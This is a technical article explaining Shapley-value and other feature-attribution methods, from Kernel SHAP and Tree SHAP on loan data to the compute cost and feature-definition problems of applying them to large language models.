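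### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, and the 23 columns of the loan data form 8,388,608. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten features.

Kernel SHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure returns Shapley values if it uses no Lasso penalty and replaces the distance-based weight with

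$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features kept. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the fit to match the baseline output and the actual prediction exactly. With 23 features, a coalition of one has a weight of about 0.043 and a coalition of 11 has about 0.00000012. Very small coalitions show what a feature does by itself, and very large ones show what the model loses without it.

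Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel gives a coalition that keeps only one feature the same weight as one that drops only one, even though the first is much further from the original input. The choice of kernel can greatly change an explanation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) explained a decision tree with ten features using each kernel, and some features had estimated effects with opposite signs under the two.

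In the toy model, the six coalitions between the empty and full ones all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 1/2, 1/2 and 1. This fit is wrong by 1/2 on four of the six coalitions. For example, it predicts 1.5 for the coalition of $x_1$ and $x_3$, where the true output is 1. Local accuracy guarantees only that the scores add up correctly for the full input, so they can still misdescribe most of what the model does when features are missing.

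In practice, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions. The default sample size is $2n+2^{11}$, or 2,094 for the loan data, according to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a page in the Alibi documentation. Each coalition needs a prediction for every background row, so explaining one applicant with 300 background rows takes 628,200 predictions. Alibi displays a warning for larger background sets. The result is an estimate, and Seldon recommends checking how much it varies before relying on it.

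### Shortcuts for linear models and trees

Sampling is unnecessary if the model's structure makes the Shapley formula simple. In a linear model with independent features, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so the average over orders collapses to one term:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-E[x_j])$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $E[x_j]$ is the feature's average in the background data. This method, Linear SHAP, takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. In the logistic loan model, suppose one condition subtracts 0.2 from $z$ and 30% of applicants meet it. An applicant who meets it gets a score of −0.2 × (1 − 0.3), or −0.14, for that condition. The constant has to be the average output, as Aas and colleagues define it. Lundberg and Lee use only the model's intercept, so the scores add up to the prediction only if the weighted averages of the features sum to zero.

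Tree SHAP estimates a tree's output when some columns are missing by working down from the top of the tree. If a question concerns a column in the coalition, it takes the branch that matches the applicant's answer. If the column is missing, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Doing this separately for every coalition takes time of order $TL2^n$ for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves (end points) each.

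Tree SHAP avoids the exponential term because each leaf depends only on the questions above it. In a tree of depth six, no leaf involves more than six columns, however many the dataset has. The algorithm goes through each tree once, tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf. This takes time of order $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and a maximum depth of $D$. It then adds the scores from separate trees, because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

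For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, $TLD^2$ is about 1.15 million steps. With 23 columns, the slow version would take about 268 billion. These figures show how the work grows and are not exact operation counts. In practice, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds. Tree SHAP also has no sampling error, which is why Seldon recommends it over Kernel SHAP when the model allows it.

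### Correlated columns

Both LIME and Kernel SHAP assume that a feature can change while the others stay the same, which rarely holds in real data. Suppose a loan dataset contains each applicant's debt, credit limit and the share of the limit in use. Replacing one applicant's debt with another's produces a row in which the share no longer equals the debt divided by the limit. The model was never trained on rows like this, so its prediction may not be sensible, but the explanation still depends on it.

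A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against a protected group on real rows but behaves fairly on the unrealistic rows that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

One solution is to fill in the missing columns with values that fit the ones still present. The two definitions of a coalition's value are

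$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

where $x_S$ stands for the columns kept and $X_{\bar S}$ for the ones replaced. The interventional version, $v_{\text{int}}$, takes the replacements from the background data without regard to the columns kept. The conditional version, $v_{\text{cond}}$, averages over cases that match those columns. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two agree only if the features are independent. They list a single fixed baseline, like the zeros in the toy model, as another common choice.

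*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how the choice of definition affects the scores for a simple linear model, $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, at (1, 1, 1). The features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 under either definition. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the interventional scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Some credit moves from $x_3$ to $x_2$ because knowing one of them now gives information about the other.

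A column can even receive credit when the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years, using health survey data from 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a conditional score because it is correlated with other columns, such as waist circumference. An auditor looking for hidden proxies for race might want such scores, but a rejected loan applicant would learn about a column that had no effect on the decision.

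They think the right definition depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two problems. For a loan model, they moved each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking, but this was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an interventional score is exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average. In the second, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by score. They found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking.

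Conditional scores require a model of how all the columns depend on each other, which can be harder to build than the model being explained. They also change if someone adds a redundant column. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent columns that both average 0, and both equal 1 for a particular applicant. Each column scores 1/2. Kumar and colleagues derive how the scores change when the dataset contains a second copy of one column. In this example, the uncopied column rises to 2/3 and the two copies get 1/6 each, although every prediction stays the same.

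Tree SHAP's weighting by training rows captures some of the dependence between columns, but Aas and colleagues found in simulations that its estimates of conditional scores could be highly inaccurate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over conditional and interventional scores as ongoing. For a loan refusal, interventional scores are probably the better choice because they give no credit to columns the model doesn't use, but the lender should check whether the scores depend on impossible applicants.

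### Readable curves, averages and counterfactuals

Explainable boosting machines avoid the problem of approximating a model by making the model itself additive. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_jf_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $g$ converts the expected outcome to a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no prediction. Each $f_j$ is a curve that the user can plot. Training improves the curves one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that no feature takes all the credit just because it came first. The algorithm also chooses which pairs of features get a term of their own.

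An explainable boosting machine could represent the toy model exactly, with a curve for $x_3$ and a surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so the user would see the interaction itself instead of seeing it split in half between them. It couldn't represent a three-way product, which limits what it can learn but also means that the plots show the whole model.

On five datasets with 13 to 30 columns, Nori and colleagues compared the explainable boosting machine with logistic regression and three kinds of tree ensemble. They measured how often each model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine came first or tied for first on four datasets. On the fifth, credit fraud, it scored 0.975, behind logistic regression at 0.979 and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, at 0.981. The comparison suggests that a readable model can give up very little accuracy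 on tables of this size. It doesn't show that readable models are more accurate, because all the models used default settings, and one ensemble's score of 0.685 on credit fraud suggests that its defaults suited the data badly.

Partial dependence plots, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, describe how an existing model responds to one feature on average. The software sets that column to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

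$$\mathrm{PD}_j(u)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}f\big(u,\,x^{(k)}_{-j}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of rows and $x^{(k)}_{-j}$ is row $k$ without column $j$. The plot is easy to read, but averaging can hide effects that cancel across rows. If $x_2$ is 1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, the plot for $x_1$ in the toy model is a flat line, even though $x_1$ changes the prediction in every row. Setting a column to the same value in every row also creates the same unrealistic combinations as interventional scores.

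Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for automated decisions, involve no scores at all. A typical search looks for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures how much the input has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching $y'$.

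Under the two-clause rule for loans, raising the risk estimate from 57 to 76 would change the prediction for the applicant in row 8403 to "Good". Raising it to 73 and having 18 satisfactory accounts instead of five would also do so. Which change is smaller depends on how $d$ weighs a point on the estimate against an extra account. The applicant can't directly set the estimate, so some methods search only among features that a person could change.

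A high Shapley value for a feature doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues use the one-feature model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At $x=1$, the feature's Shapley value is 2, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

### What the methods take for granted

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The methods described here rely on some or all of the following:

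1. There are few features, and each means something to the reader. Tables can already break this. Software often turns a category such as marital status into several columns of ones and zeros, whose separate scores mean little. Seldon lets users group these columns and get one score for the whole category.

2. Predictions are cheap. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples. Explaining one from Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. This assumption rarely causes trouble for tables, but it matters much more for large language models.

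3. There is a sensible baseline. An income of zero is a strange stand-in for "no information", and even the average prediction may be one that no real applicant would receive. The methods also use different averages. As Aas and colleagues explain, the Shapley values for a driver's risk of a crash start from the average for all drivers, while LIME starts from the average for similar drivers.

4. Features can vary independently. For tabular models, this is probably the most serious problem, since almost every real table has correlated columns. Partial dependence has the same weakness, and a counterfactual search can propose a combination that nobody could have.

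5. The model has one fixed numeric output to explain. A loan model does, though the user still has to choose its scale. Suppose two conditions each add 2 to $z$, starting from −4. On that scale they contribute equally in either order. As probabilities, they take the prediction from 1.8% to 11.9% and then to 50%, so whichever comes second seems to matter far more.

6. The model has a structure that the algorithm can exploit. Linear SHAP and Tree SHAP are fast because weighted sums and shallow trees limit how features can combine. Without such a structure, SHAP has to sample coalitions or use an approximation, such as Deep SHAP for neural networks.

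## What do these methods cost on a large language model?

Most of the computation in a model-agnostic explanation goes into repeated predictions, and a tree ensemble needs little computation for each one. With 300 trees of up to five comparisons each, a prediction takes at most 1,500 comparisons. Kernel SHAP's 628,200 predictions for one loan applicant would take fewer than a billion. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 trillion operations to process a 1,000-token prompt once, and an explanation requires processing prompts thousands of times.

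### Four runs per token

Kernel SHAP's default budget of $2n+2048$ coalitions grows slowly with the number of features $n$, while the number of possible coalitions doubles with each one:

| Features | Possible coalitions | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,070 | All |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,072 | 51% |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 2,094 | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | About $10^{301}$ | 4,048 | Practically none |

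With up to 11 features, the budget covers every coalition. With the 23 loan columns, it covers very few of them but still provides 91 coalitions for each unknown score. If each token in a 1,000-token prompt is a feature, the budget provides only four per score. Removing each token once and keeping each token on its own once would use 2,000 of the 4,048 coalitions in the budget.

Four would be plenty if the output were a sum of separate token effects. But interactions between tokens act like noise in the regression, and a small sample can't average them out. The default settings partly hide this problem. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelExplainer has selected ten features by default since version 0.47.0. On a 1,000-token prompt, the other 990 tokens would get a score of zero, whether they had no effect or had one that the sample was too small to detect.

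The computing cost follows from a rule of thumb. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, performs about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For $P$ parameters, $T$ tokens per run and $B$ background rows, an explanation takes roughly

$$2\,P\,T\,B\,(2n+2048)$$

operations. With 70 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens and a single baseline, this comes to $5.7\times10^{17}$. Hardware that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 24 minutes. Reading the prompt and writing a 200-token answer takes about $1.7\times10^{14}$ operations, so one explanation costs as much as 3,400 answers. (The rule leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, so it's slightly low. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes answers and explanations cheaper in the same proportion.)

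Longer prompts need more coalitions, and each run takes longer. At 10,000 tokens, the default budget uses about 54 times as much compute as at 1,000 and provides only 2.2 coalitions per token.

Using more background texts can multiply the number of model runs. With 100 background texts, the 1,000-token prompt would need 404,800 runs. SamplingExplainer, another explainer in SHAP, draws samples from the background data instead of using all of it, so a large set is practical. It still has to run the model enough times to estimate a score for every token.

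### Scoring an old answer or writing a new one

The cost also depends on what the user measures. One option is to keep the model's original answer and see how likely it would have been without parts of the prompt. The user attaches the answer to each reduced prompt and runs the model once. Since a transformer computes a distribution for the next token at every position, that single pass gives the probability of every token in the answer. Adding their logarithms gives one number for the coalition $S$:

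$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the answer's tokens. A 200-token answer makes each run 20% longer, so the total rises to about $6.8\times10^{17}$ operations.

The other option is to have the model generate a new answer for each coalition and measure how much that answer differs from the original. This takes 200 steps per coalition, or 809,600 steps in total. If the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, the number of operations is about the same as for scoring a fixed answer. But generating one token at a time uses the hardware much less efficiently than processing a whole text at once.

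Scoring a fixed answer is therefore usually better when it answers the user's question. But it requires the model's probabilities for text the user supplies, which not every commercial service returns. Generating new answers is especially expensive with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they reply. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per reply, explaining one answer to a 1,000-token prompt with the default budget would require generating about 20 million tokens.

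### A million calls for a hundred adjectives

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how adjectives in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. The study added random subsets drawn from 100 common adjectives to the instructions for 285 multiple-choice questions and recorded whether each of five models answered correctly. Each subset required a new call to the model, so the main experiment, with 200 subsets per question, took 57,000 calls per model. SHAP's default budget would have required 2,248 subsets per question, or 640,680 calls per model.

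Two follow-up studies used each model's five most influential adjectives. One varied the wording of the instruction and took 85,500 calls per model, and the other looked for interactions and took 142,500. The total for the five models was about 1,425,000 calls, 80% of them in the follow-ups. Most of the follow-up calls were probably unnecessary. Five adjectives have only 32 coalitions, but Malmqvist sampled 100 for each question and wording. Running all 32 once would have taken 27,360 calls per model for the three wordings, and the interaction study could have reused the answers for the original wording. Repeated calls help average out a model's randomness, but Malmqvist could have chosen the number of repeats separately.

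The main experiment has the opposite problem, with just two coalitions per unknown score. Malmqvist argues that this is enough to find the adjectives with large effects, and reports that the top ten had statistically significant effects for every model. But choosing the top ten from the same data makes significant results more likely. Malmqvist acknowledges that the scores for middling adjectives are noisier.

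A second test, with 50 questions from another benchmark, gives more reason for doubt. Each model's adjective rankings on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama-3-70B). Malmqvist concludes that an adjective's influence depends on the task, but rankings that were mostly sampling noise would also be uncorrelated. For Phi-3, the ten highest-ranked adjectives accounted for 13% of the total effect, compared with the 10% expected if all 100 adjectives were equally influential. Llama-3-70B's top ten accounted for 29% on the main benchmark, so noise is a less convincing explanation there. Repeating the experiment on the same questions with new coalitions would help show whether the rankings differ because of the task or because of noise.

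These results also weaken Malmqvist's defence of the cost of the calls as a one-time expense, which assumes that developers can reuse a model's sensitivity profile when they design prompts for other applications. A profile that doesn't carry over from one set of multiple-choice questions to another is of little use for this.

### When sampling saves almost nothing

Few studies report how far their sampled scores are from the exact ones. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a method that scores the mathematical expressions in a worked example, which users often put in a prompt to show a model how to reason through a problem. For each expression and each coalition size, the method samples up to $m$ coalitions of the other expressions. It stores the model's output for every coalition so that it never runs the same one twice.

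The test used an example with eight expressions. An exact score for one expression averages 128 differences, one for each coalition of the other seven. All eight scores together need only 256 distinct runs, because the same coalitions appear in many of the differences. The last column of this table gives the reported errors. The middle two columns follow from the algorithm, assuming that it samples separately for each expression:

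| Samples per size, $m$ | Differences used per expression | Distinct runs, on average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 of 128 | 212 of 256 | 62% |
| 15 | 76 of 128 | 255 of 256 | 45% |
| 25 | 108 of 128 | 256 of 256 | 12% |
| 35 | 128 of 128 | 256 of 256 | 0% |

In this example, $m=25$ saves essentially no computation, although Xin and colleagues conclude that it significantly reduces computation while keeping the estimates precise. Even at $m=15$, the method has run nearly every coalition and could calculate the exact scores from its stored outputs, but it leaves out many of the differences and has an error of 45%.

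Sampling would save many more runs on a longer example. With 20 expressions, exact scores need 1,048,576 runs, while the method needs at most 20,000 at $m=25$. But we can't tell from the table how large the error would be.

### Larger pieces of text

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of model runs. Grouping tokens into larger features and reusing stored outputs for repeated inputs both do this without changing the Shapley formula. Most other methods rely on an assumption about the model, and their scores can be wrong if that assumption is false.

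Grouping tokens is the simplest approach. If a user divides the 1,000-token prompt into five passages, there are only 32 coalitions. Running all of them takes about $4.5\times10^{15}$ operations on the 70-billion-parameter model, less than a hundredth of the number needed to score every token with the default budget. The passages' scores have no sampling error because every coalition is run.

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, used Shapley values to explain GPT-5.2's ratings of company risk, from 0 to 10, based on the risk sections of annual filings. They treated all the text under one heading as a single feature. For large US companies, these sections average about 13.5 pages but only five headings, so a typical filing has $2^5 = 32$ coalitions. For Silicon Valley Bank's last filing before its collapse in 2023, the model gave an average rating of 10. Credit risks contributed 4.04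 points, and market and liquidity risks contributed 2.75.

The explanation for the bank took an average of 9.73 seconds, but this figure is misleading because the model never rated a shortened filing. Chen and Guo gave it the full text and asked it, in one prompt, to list the scores that all 64 combinations of the bank's six headings should receive. These estimates may differ from how the model would behave if a section were missing. Chen and Guo also told it in the prompt to give the empty combination a score of 0.

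Comparing filings from two years for the shoe company Crocs, with a separate model call for each coalition, took about two minutes and nine seconds for six headings. This is a better guide to how long removing text takes, and the time is still reasonable for a document that an analyst might spend an hour reading.

Grouping features loses detail. From a score of 4.04 for "Credit Risks", a reader can't tell which of the many sentences under that heading mattered. Splitting the section into smaller parts increases the computation again, since 20 paragraphs have more than a million coalitions. SHAP can organise features into a hierarchy and use only coalitions that fit it. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that depends on how the user groups the features.

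### Storing answers and sliding windows

Randomness adds to the problem when a language model writes new answers, because it usually samples its output and can give two different answers for the same coalition. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects three properties of Shapley values: the scores should add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs, features with equal effects should get equal scores, and a feature with no effect should get zero.

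The comparison covers four methods. The plain method calls the model again every time a coalition appears in the Shapley formula, while the cached method stores the first answer and reuses it. The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. Leave-one-out removes each feature once. The call counts below are for ten features, and those for the last two methods assume that the software reuses answers within a window and for the full prompt.

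| Method | Calls | Scores add up | Equal effects, equal scores | No effect, zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Window of three | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Two features, $a$ and $b$, show why the plain method's scores don't add up to the right total. The output for $a$ alone is added in the score for $a$ and subtracted in the score for $b$, each time with a weight of 1/2. If the model's first answer for $a$ alone has a value of 0.8 and its second has a value of 0.6, the two terms don't cancel and the total is off by 0.1.

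The plain method's other two guarantees are also weaker than they appear in the table. Naudot and colleagues point out that they apply only if the sampled outputs are the same. A feature with no real effect often gets a small score because the model happened to phrase an answer differently.

Caching restores all three properties and needs a tenth of the calls. However, the properties hold only for the stored answers, and a new run with an empty cache can produce different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition gives steadier scores, but averaging ten would take as many calls as running without a cache. The number of calls still doubles with every added feature, so caching alone can't make token-level scores practical.

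The sliding window avoids this doubling by assuming that distant features don't interact. Suppose a prompt has three sentences, and the first two each state the fact that the model needs to answer correctly. Either one is enough, so their Shapley values are 1/2 each. With a window of two sentences, the first sentence gets 1/2. The second gets 1/2 in the first window and 0 in the next, where the first sentence is always present, so its average is 1/4. If the fact is in the first and third sentences instead, no window contains both, so both score zero, even though the model can't answer correctly without at least one of them.

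Naudot and colleagues tested the methods by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. The cached method's scores were the most consistently similar to the plain method's, while the similarity fluctuated for leave-one-out and was in between for the window of three. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the plain and cached methods, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window of three.

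The conclusion that small windows can be a good compromise may not extend to ordinary text. A window of three covers much of a ten-item list, but a long document can repeat or qualify a fact many pages later. A window of three also needs many calls when applied to individual tokens, up to 7,984 for a 1,000-token prompt. Sharing stored answers between windows reduces this to 3,996, about the same as Kernel SHAP's default.

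### Exact scores for a simpler predictor

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to find which parts of a source text support a particular word in an answer, such as a name or a year. It calculates Shapley values for individual tokens without sampling, but it explains a nearest-neighbour predictor, not the language model itself.

The method first stores each token of the source text with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a word in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer up to that word, then finds the $K$ stored entries with the most similar embeddings. These entries vote on the next token, with closer ones counting for more. A coalition is worth 1 if the vote supports the word the language model wrote, and 0 if it doesn't.

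This predictor's structure makes the Shapley formula easy to compute, as shallow trees do for Tree SHAP. An entry can affect the vote only if it is among the $K$ nearest, so the algorithm can count the coalitions in which it makes a difference instead of evaluating each one. For $N$ source tokens, this takes time of order $N^2$, or $N$ if $K=1$. Suppose $K=1$ and only the two closest entries match the word in the answer. Either is enough if the other is missing, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and every other entry gets 0.

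Xiao and colleagues compared TokenShapley with ContextCite, a 2024 method that removes random sets of sentences, measures how the language model's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. They used questions about Wikipedia pages on which people had marked the passage containing the answer. The two methods had nearly the same F1 score (which combines precision and recall), 0.417 for TokenShapley and 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 samples.

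A test on news summaries is more relevant to explaining the language model. It measured how much less likely the original summary became after the highest-scoring sentences were removed. With Llama-3-8B, the log probability fell by 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 samples and by 1.01 for TokenShapley. As Xiao and colleagues note, ContextCite had an advantage because it directly optimises this measure. Still, the result suggests that the sentences with the best evidence for an answer aren't always the ones the model relied on most. TokenShapley finds supporting evidence with little compute, but using it to explain the language model assumes that the nearest-neighbour predictor and the model rely on the same tokens.

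### Assuming that few interactions matter

Another approach keeps the language model and assumes that its output depends on relatively few combinations of features. Any function of coalitions has an exact Fourier expansion,

$$v(S)=\sum_{U\subseteq N}F(U)\,(-1)^{|S\cap U|}$$

where $N$ is the set of features and each coefficient $F(U)$ belongs to one group of features $U$. The sign depends on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of the group's members. There are as many coefficients as coalitions, but many may be zero. The toy model $x_1x_2+x_3$ has eight coefficients, of which five are non-zero:

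| Group | None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

If we add 997 tokens that have no effect, the number of possible coalitions rises to $2^{1000}$, but there are still only five non-zero coefficients. The Shapley values follow directly from them:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{U\ni i,\ |U|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(U)}{|U|}$$

For the toy model, this gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1, as before.

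*SPEX* (2025) uses this idea to find the large coefficients without running every coalition. It chooses coalitions in patterns that combine the coefficients into known groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the algorithm can identify it, subtract it and use what remains to find others. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method to score interactions among roughly 1,000 features, while an earlier framework could handle only about 20.

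The evidence for SPEX comes from experiments, not from a proof that it will work on language models. The algorithm it adapts failed on every problem in *SPEX* before modification, and the paper leaves the theoretical analysis of the modified version to future work. If a model's output depends on many small interactions, there may be no short list of large coefficients to find.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. It removes parts of the prompt at random, records the model's outputs and trains boosted trees to predict them. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees, which takes no further runs. The trees are a shallow stand-in for the large model, so the explanation can be only as accurate as they are. Users can also run estimators of this kind through shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and feature interactions.

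ProxySPEX avoids these runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of features matters together, some of its smaller subgroups should matter too. A double negative can violate this assumption. Suppose removing either negation reverses the model's answer, and removing both restores it. Each negation then has no effect on its own when averaged over the presence and absence of the other, so trees built by choosing one useful feature at a time can miss the pair. A user can check for such failures by comparing estimated outputs with the model's real ones on coalitions left out of the fit, which takes some additional runs.

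## Do words and generated text fit the idea of features and predictions?

Before LIME or SHAP can explain a text model, someone has to decide what counts as a feature, what should replace a removed feature, and which number to treat as the output. These decisions are fairly easy for the loan data, where each column holds the same measurement in every row. But a prompt has no columns, words have no obvious neutral value, and the output is a series of probability distributions.

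### Tokens and columns

Suppose we put restaurant reviews in a table with one column for each position in the text. In "The food was not good", the fourth column contains "not". In "I thought the food was not good", it contains "food", although the complaint is the same, so an average score for column four would mean very little. Substituting values from background data doesn't help either. SHAP can replace one applicant's 35 months with another's 55, but replacing "not" with the fourth word of "The soup arrived cold" gives "The food was cold good".

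Many older text classifiers use a more suitable table, with a column for each word in the vocabulary showing how often it occurs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a newsgroup classifier that worked with single words, so "Posting" was the same feature wherever it appeared, and a post without it was an ordinary input.

In a transformer, the same word can be a different feature in different contexts, because attention soon gives "good" a different vector in "not good" than in "very good". Tokens that are only parts of words are even harder to interpret. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". A reader learns little from a score for "sp", and removing it leaves "ending", a real word with an unrelated meaning.

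### Removing "not"

A toolkit can delete a token, mask it with a placeholder, replace it with padding (the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long) or substitute another word. Here is what each option does to "The food was not good", if every word is one token:

| Replacement for "not" | Text | Position of "good" | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | The food was not good | 5 | Correct | Negative |
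| Deletion | The food was good | 4 | Correct | Positive |
| Mask token | The food was [mask] good | 5 | Has a gap | Depends on the missing word |
| Three dots | The food was ... good | 5 | Reads like a pause | Probably positive |
| Padding | The food was [padding] good | 5 | Depends on the software | Probably positive |
| "very" | The food was very good | 5 | Correct | Strongly positive |
| "never" | The food was never good | 5 | Correct | Negative |

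If the software replaces a word with padding and makes the attention layers ignore it, the model reads the same words as after a deletion, but the words that follow can keep their old positions. If the attention layers don't ignore the padding, the model has to process a symbol that it rarely or never had to interpret in training. BERT has had more training with mask tokens, because it learned language partly by predicting masked words, but developers usually train a sentiment classifier on complete reviews afterwards. Most models that generate text have no mask token.

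As a made-up example, suppose a classifier gives the original sentence a 5% chance of being positive. If it gives 95% after deletion, 70% with the dots and 4% with "never", then the score for "not" is −90, −65 or +1 percentage points. The last score means that "not" and "never" had about the same effect, rather than that the classifier ignored "not".

Removing "good" causes a different problem. Deleting it leaves "The food was not", an incomplete review for which the classifier still returns a probability. Replacing it with "bad" gives "The food was not bad", which is mild praise, so "good" would appear to make the original review more negative.

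SHAP and LIME also remove several tokens at once, which can leave much stranger text. A coalition might keep only "The", "not" and "good", or only "food was". Miglani and colleagues warn that deleting tokens or replacing them with padding can produce text outside the natural data distribution, where the model's outputs may not be accurate. They don't measure how much the scores change when the replacement changes, so a user can't tell from their warning how large the error is likely to be.

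### SHAP's masks and segments

SHAP hides text with a component called a masker. By default, it replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with three dots if the tokenizer has none. It can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single placeholder, so hiding "food was not" leaves "The ... good". This looks more like ordinary writing than three placeholders in a row, but it changes the position of every later word.

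The text masker returns only one version of the text for each set of hidden words and does not average over background examples, so the explanation depends on how the placeholder that replaces those words affects the model's output.

The partition explainer, SHAP's usual choice for text, uses a hierarchy of tokens and can give one score to a whole segment, which is easier to read than a separate score for each piece of a word. However, the segments don't always follow the meaning. In SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, the explainer splits the amount "£1.3m" in an article about Welsh rugby at the decimal point. One segment ends with "£1." and gets a score of −0.016, and the next starts with "3m" and gets 0.013, so neither score is for the full amount.

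### Replacements that make sense

Captum gives the user more control over the replacements. The simplest option for text, according to Captum, is to treat each token as present or absent, but Miglani and colleagues recommend templates instead. In their example, the prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The features are the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and their replacements are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her".

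Every replacement is a plausible value for its slot, just as another applicant's account age would be. "Palm Coast" is also replaced as a unit. The city's score then has a clear meaning because it compares Palm Coast with Seattle. Captum can also draw replacements from a list, so the user could compare "Dave" with many common first names.

The combinations can still be wrong. If the explainer replaces the city but not the state, Dave lives in "Seattle, FL". If it replaces the name but not the pronoun, the prompt refers to Sarah's interests as "His". Captum lets the user group the city with the state and the name with the pronoun, but each group then gets a single score. Correlated columns in the loan data cause the same problem, but with text it occurs in almost any sentence.

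Templates also require someone to mark the features and think of replacements for each prompt, which is reasonable for a study of one sentence but impractical for a service that receives thousands of different prompts. Miglani and colleagues leave automatic selection of features and replacements to future work.

Larger features make the replacement easier. In another example, Miglani and colleagues use Captum to score four sample movie reviews in a prompt that asks a model to classify a fifth. Removing a sample leaves a normal prompt with three samples, so no substitute is needed. All four samples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", including −0.28 for a sample that was itself positive. This result would be useful to a developer who expected the samples to help.

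### Choosing an output

After defining the input features, the user still needs to choose an output number to explain. A 200-token answer from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary involves 20 million next-token probabilities. Toolkits usually reduce these to a score for one token, the log probability of the whole answer, or a measure of how much the answer changes when the model generates it again.

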